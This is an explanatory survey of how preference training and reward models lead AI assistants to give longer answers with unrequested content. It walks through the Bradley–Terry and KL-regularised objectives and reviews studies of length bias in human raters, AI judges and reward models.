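# How preference training for helpfulness changes the length and unprompted content of model answers

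## How assistants are trained, and what counts as unprompted content

Preference training is a stage in building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model using judgments of which of two answers is better. Every well-known chatbot has gone through some form of it. It makes answers more useful to most people, and it often makes them longer by adding explanations, background and warnings that nobody requested. Earlier training stages also affect the length of answers, so the whole training sequence is needed to explain why.

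### From completing text to answering questions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009. Lambert calls this reply concise, and it is compared with the base model's, but it includes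 dates that the prompt did not ask for.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers show the model example prompts with answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to start turning GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models. The model also learns from the examples where to stop. Each example answer ends with a marker, and in use the model keeps writing until it produces that marker. It therefore learns habits of length before anyone compares two of its answers.

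### Preference pairs and the reward model

To collect comparisons, developers sample several answers to one prompt and ask raters which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that some guesses may have been wrong. Developers now often use another AI model to judge the answers.

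A reward model then learns to imitate the raters. It is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it gives each answer a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose judgments were not used in training, the models correctly predicted only about 70% of the choices.

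The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different scoring rules can therefore explain the same comparisons, and that a feature unrelated to quality can look just like one that is related to it. If the longer answer in each pair is also the more accurate one, the raters' choices don't show which of the two features they preferred. The score doesn't help either, because it covers the whole answer and doesn't show which sentence earned it.

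### Optimisation against the reward

The last step of the classic procedure trains the assistant. Researchers call the model at this step the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judgments come from people.

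A reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it has seen, so developers charge the policy for wandering off. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

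new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A small but consistent bonus for some feature of the text can therefore have a very large effect. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so, as Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

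Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in a paper of that name. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula so that the policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on the preference pairs then widens the gap in relative probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

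Few recent assistants stop at preference training. After SFT and training on about a million preference pairs, Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes newer recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Because preference training is now one stage among several, nobody can determine its effect from the finished assistant alone.

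### Length, information and what nobody requested

The length of an answer, the information in it, and how much of it the user did not request are easy to confuse. The three invented answers below respond to a user who asks whether they can freeze cooked rice.

| Answer | Words | What it adds to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 1 | Nothing |
| Yes. Cool it and freeze it within an hour: bacteria in warm rice can make a toxin that reheating does not destroy. | 22 | Advice that can prevent food poisoning |
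| Yes. You can freeze cooked rice, and many people find that freezing cooked rice is a convenient way to store any leftovers. | 22 | Next to nothing |

The second and third answers are equally long, and each contains 21 words that the question did not call for, so a word count cannot distinguish them. The second is better because its extra words add a fact that serves what the person is trying to do, while the third adds only padding. Not every added fact improves an answer. "Rice is a staple food in much of Asia" is informative, but it would help the cook no more than the padding does.

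People are good at this kind of selection. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had volunteers answer questions such as "Do you have iced tea?" on behalf of, for example, a café that had only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Most went beyond a bare "no", usually by mentioning the iced coffee. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the alternatives fixed and changed the asker's apparent purpose, and the volunteers changed what they offered to match. Only 8% of their replies offered no alternative, and 3% listed everything. GPT-3 listed everything in 42% of its replies, or 9% when the researchers put a worked example with explicit reasoning before the question. GPT-3 is now many generations old and its figures are out of date, but the same distinction between relevant and indiscriminate extras separates the second and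 third answers about rice.

Unprompted content is material that the user did not ask for and the answer did not need. Need is judged against the minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest one that is still correct, clear and enough for the request. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a test of 304 prompts in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, and they count how many characters a model's reply runs beyond it. If "Yes." is the minimum for the rice question, the useful answer and the padded one would score almost the same, at 110 and 119 extra characters. They avoid this problem by choosing prompts for which a short reply is clearly best: messages with no real content, questions with a single fact for an answer, and requests for one line of code. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing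 about the minimum.

Outside such cases, the minimum is a matter of judgment. A cautious cook might think any answer about freezing rice needs the warning, in which case only the third answer contains unprompted content. Developers have to make the same choice on a larger scale when they set an assistant's defaults. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks whether an assistant with no further guidance should respond to a request for code with a detailed explanation or just with code that runs.

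A short answer can be structurally complete, with no sentence broken off, and still leave out information that the user wanted. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports this from experiments with a method for ending answers early. The method cut the number of generated tokens by 47.6% across three small open models while mostly preserving answer quality.

Unprompted content comes in several kinds, and the question about rice can illustrate most of them:

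- explanation, or the reasons behind the answer ("Freezing stops bacteria from growing");
- background on the subject at large ("Rice is a staple food in much of Asia");
- caveats, which cover warnings, limits and hedges ("The texture may vary with the type of rice");
- restatement of the question or of the answer just given ("So yes, freezing cooked rice is fine");
- formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points around something that would fit in a sentence;
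- offers of more help ("Would you like some recipes for leftovers?").

These kinds of unprompted content overlap. The warning about the toxin, for example, is both a caveat and an explanation. Formatting differs from the other kinds because it can add length without adding any claim. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", from Tülu 3 70B before and after its preference training. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one is longer and has numbered lists, bold labels and separate sections on applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. This is a single pair of answers, picked as an illustration, but it is a fair example of an answer getting longer without giving much more information.

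### Why the extra text matters

Users have to read unneeded text or scroll past it to find the answer. The extra text also uses electricity and costs money, since computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens and companies usually charge developers by the token. Borisov and colleagues estimate that a few dozen unneeded tokens waste as much energy as an LED bulb uses in a few seconds, which is negligible for one reply but substantial for a service with heavy traffic.

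For training, the more serious worry is whether people's judgments of helpfulness reflect how much an answer helps them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people read a model's answers to test questions and estimated how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some with a short one (34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

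Most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects, and being confident in one answer differs from choosing between two. But raters who cannot check an answer are in a similar position to these participants. If length sways raters in the same way, the reward model will learn from choices in which raters treated looking thorough as being helpful.

### Three possible sources

Contractors evaluated the finished InstructGPT models using written instructions, which listed not rambling or repeating the question as one mark of a helpful answer. The model still gave what Ouyang and colleagues call "long hedging answers to simple questions". The habit could have come from the pretraining text, much of which explains things to readers who never asked a particular question. It could also have come from the example answers, if the people who wrote them tended to include extra context, or from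 preference training, if the raters, or the reward model that imitated them, favoured longer answers regardless of the instructions.

The formula for the best policy combines these sources by multiplying an answer's starting probability, which reflects pretraining and the example answers, by a factor that depends on the reward. A padded answer may be common because the starting model already made it likely, because padding earns a higher reward, or both. The sources are also hard to separate in the data. Most of the answers that the InstructGPT contractors compared came from models that had been through SFT, so the contractors could only choose among the kinds of answers that earlier stages had already made likely.

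## Whether human and AI raters prefer longer answers

OpenAI told the contractors who evaluated InstructGPT that a helpful answer does not ramble, but the model still rambled. Raters may favour longer answers regardless of their instructions. But the longer of two answers may also be the better one, so counting how often longer answers win is not enough to show a bias towards length.

### What annotators are told about length

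Few developers publish their instructions to raters. NVIDIA did so with a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The annotators scored each answer on five scales, then said which of the two they preferred and how strongly. One scale ran from succinct to verbose, but a verbose answer was not necessarily a bad one. Under the guidelines, an answer to a yes-or-no question counts as verbose if it says "yes", restates the question and explains the reasons, whether the extra length comes from repetition or useful detail.

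In most cases this score was not supposed to affect the ranking directly. Annotators were instead to count irrelevant detail against an answer's clarity and missing information against its completeness. They could let length decide only when two answers tied on everything more important, and then they were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

So far this favours brevity, if anything. But the guidelines also ask annotators to prefer answers that use relevant extra explanation to make things clearer. An unrequested explanation can therefore help or hurt an answer, depending on whether the annotator finds it relevant. In the earlier example about freezing rice, the warning about the toxin would presumably help and the remark about Asian diets would hurt. The caveat about texture could do either.

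Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for words such as "concise", "verbose", "detailed" and "thorough", and found at least one in 31.2% of them. The share was 38.0% for programming tasks, where annotators had to check that the code had enough comments. These shares are high for a criterion meant mainly to break ties. But the count combines praise for brevity with praise for detail, and an annotator who writes "more detailed" may mean that the other answer left something out.

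### Reversing the lengths of legal documents

Legal work is a difficult case because a careful document often has good reason to be long. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting a client email about the terms of a merger. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to do each task at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") on six properties, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience made 1,530 comparisons between documents of different levels.

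The lawyers chose the document that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and the excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer document would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly, so the lawyers were clearly doing something other than counting words. A wider gap in length also did not make them more likely to choose the longer document. They picked the better one 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If length influenced them, which document was longer mattered more than how much longer it was.

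To separate length from quality, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which document in each pair was longer. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one, still prompting for the lower level of quality. The gap in length stayed about the same, so if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers made 300 judgments on these new pairs, which the researchers matched with the same lawyers' judgments on the original pairs.

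| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document preferred when longer | Excellent document preferred when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If length had made no difference, and the rewriting had changed nothing else, the overall figure would have stayed at 70.3%. If length had been the only thing that mattered, it would have fallen to the mirror image, 29.7%. Yang and colleagues place the actual result between these extremes with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage that the excellent document has for reasons other than length, and L the advantage of being longer, both in percentage points:

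70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues say that this 66% is not a clean measure of bias. The longer versions may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to give them credit. Good legal writing often has to cover exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes words. Rewriting a document to a target length can also change its quality in other ways. The figure overstates the bias if the model added sound analysis to reach the target, and understates it if the model added padding that made the document worse. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps an excellent document exactly as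 much as being shorter hurts it, which the experiment did not test.

The lawyers had also scored documents one at a time against detailed checklists written by legal experts. On these checklists, the better document, which was again nearly always the longer one, scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Length may have less influence on people who have to look for particular points. It is equally possible that the checklists missed real differences in quality, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Comparing two documents took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one took 4.7. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

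### Evidence from other human judgments

Raters' preference for longer answers varies between datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the best-known preference datasets, the chosen and rejected texts are almost the same length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. The examples they print are whole dialogues, in which both versions share all the earlier turns. If they measured whole dialogues, the difference would be a larger percentage of the final answers' length, but it would still be only 16 characters. These averages could combine opposite preferences, because the dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A rater might prefer a long answer to a question about cooking and a short refusal to a request for help with a crime.

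Expertise does not seem to remove the preference for longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The answers the clinicians preferred were systematically longer than those they rejected, but longer answers were not safer. Long answers were marked inaccurate in about 50% of ratings, against 24% for short answers, and the figures for harmful content were similar. Long case descriptions also led to more failures than short ones, so the longer answers may have been responses to harder cases. These figures therefore do not show that adding words to an answer makes it more dangerous.

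The clinicians rarely chose the answer in a pair that they had marked as more harmful (4.0% of comparisons) or less accurate (2.1%). Much more often, they saw no difference in safety and had to decide on other grounds. Elhassan and colleagues fitted one model that predicted the choices from accuracy and harmlessness, and another that used length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features. The surface features explained slightly more of the choices, accounting for 51.6% of the total explained by the two models, compared with 48.3% for accuracy and harmlessness. But clarity and completeness were the clinicians' own ratings, and completeness improves the substance of a medical answer as well as its appearance. The result does not show how much of the preference was due to length alone.

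In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some people read the answers, and others heard a computer voice read the same words aloud. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the same increase in length raised the average rating by 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

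Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners have less opportunity to use length as a shortcut because they cannot skim an answer or see its size at a glance. Readers' comments also mentioned "detail" more, while listeners' comments more often mentioned the user and whether the answer would help. These comments give the explanation some support, but a long answer is also less convenient to hear than to read. A listener who gives less credit for length may be right that ten spoken steps are hard to remember. The language models also wrote their answers for readers, and answers written for speech might get different ratings.

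Raters' preferences may also depend on whether they see answers side by side. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation made people trust a suggested news headline more. The experiment used 99 participants and models that are now outdated. Participants ranked responses with explanations as more trustworthy than one without when they compared several, but the type of response made no significant difference when they rated each one separately. The ranking may exaggerate the value of explaining, because the response without an explanation included a statement that the model had thought carefully, and some participants said this made them trust it less.

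Preference data come from comparisons, while people using a chatbot usually see one answer at a time. If Sharma and colleagues' result holds more widely, raters may reward explanations that users would hardly notice. It probably doesn't hold everywhere, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers. But their participants estimated the chance that an answer was right, while Sharma and colleagues measured trust in an assistant that suggests headlines.

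### How AI judges respond to length

AI judges are cheaper and faster than human raters, and Wang and colleagues list UltraFeedback and Nectar among the public datasets in which GPT-4 replaced human annotators. If the AI judge prefers longer answers, the training data will reflect that preference.

Judges differ a great deal in this respect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge 50 pairs, each with an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expansions were meant to add no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Scores in the table below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so +1 would mean it always chose the longer version. The last column gives the same kind of score for choosing Markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) over plain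 prose with the same content.

| Judge model | Preference for the longer version | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six choices, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which may have made the two Gemini judges more likely to choose them if models favour text like their own.

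Soumik also made 25 pairs by cutting full answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges recognised the omissions, choosing the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A judge can therefore value completeness and still give credit for padding, though Claude and GPT-4o gave little credit for padding.

Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in at least 73% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to establish what readers in general like, but a developer who used one of these judges might train a model to produce more bullet points than users want, even if length didn't affect the judge's choices.

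The judges in Soumik's experiment are now more than a generation old, but newer ones still tend to rate longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. An answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.31 places higher out of eight and score 0.59 points more on a scale from 0 to 5. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

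These are associations, since nobody lengthened the answers while keeping their content fixed. The judges also scored completeness, source quality and how easily a reader could check each answer. Explanations and citations improve an answer's scores on all three and also make it longer. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the judges were medically right to prefer the longer ones. The figures pool all eight judges and may hide differences between judges as large as those Soumik found.

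### Why the longer answer can win when the wordier writer does not

Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote each one. Their result does not mean that models which usually write more get better scores overall. The two patterns can even run in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two writers and two questions:

| | Writer A | Writer B |
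|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 100 words, score 6 | 500 words, score 8 |
| Question 2 | 400 words, score 9 | 200 words, score 6 |
| Average | 250 words, score 7.5 | 350 words, score 7 |

The longer answer scores higher on both questions, but Writer A has the higher average score despite using fewer words on average. This could happen if each writer says more when they know more. Writer A might know a lot about the second question and little about the first, and Writer B the reverse. Length would then be a sign of knowledge within each question, but a general habit of writing at length would not raise a writer's score.

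A judge who rewarded length alone would normally rank habitually wordy writers higher. If a judge doesn't rank them higher, that is some evidence that the judge is responding to something else. It isn't conclusive, because wordy writers may also make more mistakes, and the penalty for those mistakes may cancel the reward for length.

In preference training, raters choose between answers to the same prompt, so the comparison within a question is the one that matters. Those choices could favour the longer answer even if the resulting average scores show no advantage for wordy models. A reward model trained on the choices could learn this preference, and a developer who looked only at the averages would miss it.

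### A sign of completeness or a shortcut

There is a good case that raters are right to favour longer answers. Readers can skip a paragraph they don't need, but they may not know when an answer lacks a warning. The HelpSteer3 guidelines penalise omissions for much the same reason. When raters judge on behalf of an unknown user, as the InstructGPT contractors did, an answer that covers several possible needs is also safer than one that addresses a single need, which may be the wrong one. On this view, much of the 66% in the legal experiment could be credit for real analysis, and the clinicians could have preferred longer answers because they were complete.

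Raters may use length as a shortcut because checking every claim in two long answers is slow, while anyone can see at once which is longer. The lawyers typically spent under two minutes on a comparison, even though the documents in half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. Longer answers are often better, so a rater who relies on length will usually be right as long as the writers don't pad. The weaker effect in audio fits this account, as does Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where the extra confidence did not come with better judgment of which answers were right.

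Soumik's padded pairs are the clearest evidence that some judges reward length without added information, but those judges were AI models. Models don't get tired or bored, so haste can't explain their preference as it might explain a person's. They may have learned it from human judgments in their training, or from writing in which longer explanations tend to be better. The most direct test for people is to have them compare rewritten pairs that differ only in length, which a later section covers.

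Both explanations are probably true of some raters and some prompts. A rater looking for completeness needs a clearer idea of what the user wants, while a rater in a hurry needs more time or a smaller task. The record of a comparison looks the same in either case unless it includes the rater's written justification.

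## How a reward model learns to use length

Most preference datasets favor longer answers by a modest margin, but a reward model's scores can correlate with length much more strongly than those preferences do.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured both the lean in the data and the dependence in the scores. They built their reward models on Llama 7B, a small Meta model that is now several generations old, and used three datasets with different kinds of labels:

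- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions, such as why adults don't roll out of bed.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange forums. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short conversational replies, and nobody compared them. A model wrote both replies, one of them after an added instruction such as to be unhelpful, and that one counts as rejected.

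| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| How often the reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The last row shows the correlation between length and score among eight generated answers to the same prompt, averaged over many prompts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that scores rise in a straight line with length. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that length predicts, which is about half for WebGPT.

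### Why a small lean can produce a strong correlation

WebGPT has the smallest lean and the strongest correlation, so the correlation is not just a magnified version of the lean. A reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would do best on WebGPT by scoring the longer one ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 55.7% chance of being preferred. The bonus is small, but nothing else would affect the score, so the score would rank every pair by length.

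Answer length can correlate strongly with a reward model's scores even when the bonus for length is small, because the correlation depends on how much other features affect the score. Human raters may choose an answer because its facts are right or its reasoning is sound, but a small model often can't check either, while it can always detect length. If it fails to learn the other reasons, even a small bonus for length will account for most of the differences between its scores.

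The WebGPT results fit this explanation, since the reward model was only 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the rule "choose the longer answer". The RLCD results fit it less well, because the reward model beat the rule by 16.9 points, so it had learned a good deal besides length, and the correlation was still 0.67. The correlations also come from a different set of answers than the percentages. Eight answers from one model may be similar in quality, which would leave length as one of the main differences.

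A slight preference for longer answers can also have large effects on answers longer than any in the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries in which the preferred summary was only slightly longer on average. They used five separately pretrained models, hoping that different models would make different mistakes. All five pushed a summariser towards summaries much longer than those the raters had preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the models extrapolating in the same way. The models learn from the comparisons that slightly longer is slightly better, but the comparisons contain few examples that show where this stops being true.

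### Which pairs the model is confident about

To find out how the dependence on length arises, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data and recorded its confidence on every pair after each pass except the first. This confidence is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. It is large and positive when the model clearly ranks the answers as the label does, near zero when the model barely distinguishes them, and large and negative when the model is confidently wrong.

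Most pairs had an average confidence near zero, meaning that the model barely distinguished the two answers even after several passes. When the researchers grouped the pairs by confidence, the share in which the preferred answer was longer rose steadily with confidence. When the model was confident and right, the preferred answer was usually longer. Its confident mistakes were usually pairs in which it scored a longer answer much higher than the preferred one. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

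Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy pairs, in which length predicts the right answer, have a disproportionate effect on training. But these pairs can't be the only source of the dependence on length. When they retrained on low-confidence pairs, keeping about half of the data, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy dropped to 59.5%, about the same as always choosing the longer answer.

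The researchers had more success when they added pairs in which an answer to the prompt was preferred to an answer to an unrelated prompt. These pairs were not designed to teach the model about length, but they reduced the correlation to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. This is some of the best evidence that length dominates when the model finds little else to learn. Increasing the model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only marginally.

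### When the longer answer is usually better

Another explanation for the confident errors is that the reward model was right and the raters were wrong. Suppose raters compare 240 pairs. They ignore length and choose the better answer 75% of the time, but the longer answer happens to be better in 200 of the pairs.

| | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
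| Longer answer is better | 150 | 50 |
| Shorter answer is better | 10 | 30 |

The longer answer wins 160 of the 240 comparisons. Suppose a reward model always gives the better answer a higher score. It disagrees with the raters on 60 pairs, and in 50 of those it favours the longer answer. If these disagreements were counted as errors, they would seem to depend on length, even though the model gives no credit for length.

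The same problem affects a common way of measuring length bias. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and tested them separately on pairs where the longer answer was preferred (58% of the total) and pairs where the shorter one was.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
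|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

A model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% when the longer answer won and 0% when the shorter one won, so Zhao and colleagues treat a gap between the two scores as a sign of length bias. But the perfect reward model in the example would score 94% and 38%, a larger gap than either real model's. Mistaken labels don't so easily explain the difference between the two real models, since both faced the same ones. The models did equally well when the longer answer won, but Gemma did 9 points worse when the shorter one won. If Gemma were simply worse at judging quality, it should have done worse in both cases.

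The 58% may also seem high, because Oprea and Bâra found almost no difference in average length between the chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF. But the averages can be similar even when the preferred answer is more often the longer one, since a few very long rejected answers can offset many preferred answers that are only slightly longer.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the scores against length. The scores rise almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flatten and sometimes fall slightly. This seems reasonable for conversational replies, where the first few sentences usually contain most of the useful content. It also suggests that reward models do not always extrapolate as badly as the ones for summaries did.

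### What happens when developers balance the data

Singhal and colleagues tried removing the preference for longer answers from the training data. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
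|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation before balancing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy before balancing | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced model was barely better than chance, so the original model had probably learned little except length. On Stack, the balanced model still picked the preferred answer 61.9% of the time without favouring longer ones, which shows that the data contain other features a model can learn. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected because balancing discards at least 11% of the pairs on WebGPT, 19% on Stack and 26% on RLCD. The test pairs were also not balanced, so length still helped to predict the preferred answer, and a model that ignored it was at a disadvantage.

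RLCD is the puzzling case, because the correlation hardly changed. One possibility is that the longer replies really were better. In the invented example, a developer could balance the data by discarding half of the 160 pairs that the longer answer won:

| | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 75 | 50 |
| Shorter answer is better | 5 | 30 |

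Each kind of answer now wins 80 times, but the longer answer is still better in 125 of the 160 pairs. A reward model that gives better answers higher scores will therefore still tend to give longer answers higher scores. A correlation between length and score that remains after balancing does not prove that the model rewards length itself.

Balancing can even teach the model to penalise length. In the original example, the better answer won 75% of the time whether it was longer or shorter. In the balanced version, it wins 60% of the time when it is longer (75 of 125) and 86% when it is shorter (30 of 35). To fit these figures, a reward model has to add about 1.1 points to the better answer and subtract about 0.7 from the longer one. The raters had no preference for shorter answers; the developer introduced the penalty by discarding pairs according to which answer won.

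*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem for DPO, which uses the same formula. In its simplified model, an irrelevant feature can influence training in two ways. The preferred answers may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with the features that determine the choice, which the paper calls leakage. Both come from the data source, so collecting more pairs from it removes neither. Balancing removes the difference in averages but leaves the correlation with quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own method, which cancels the average difference in style.

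RLCD may also have a problem because its preferred and rejected replies come from different instructions, so any habit that one instruction encourages can help a model tell them apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar effect when two particular models write all the preferred and rejected answers. DPO taught the trained model to distinguish the answers in those pairs without a matching improvement in the model itself. This happened less with a varied pool of models. If RLCD's helpful replies share some habit that usually comes with length, balancing would leave that habit in place.

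### How the direction depends on the data

Whether reward models favour longer answers varies by dataset. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between its scores and answer length was about −0.3. They point out that a short refusal is often harmless. Preferences about length also vary across datasets for assistants that answer questions about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that the longer answer was preferred in 31.5% of pairs in one such dataset, 59.8% in another and 67.8% in a third.

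*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on the helpful and harmless data together. Across 4,000 scored answers, longer ones tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for reward models built on three different base models. These correlations are lower than those of Singhal and colleagues, as one would expect if the harmlessness judgments favour shorter answers. Shen and colleagues also pooled answers to different prompts, whose average scores can differ, and this noise can weaken the correlation.

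Some researchers treat length as a confounder, meaning that it affects the labels and is also related to the qualities people want in an answer. A reward model that relies on length can therefore do well on test data from the same source as its training data, because the shortcut works there too. It fails when the policy starts to produce long answers that lack those qualities.

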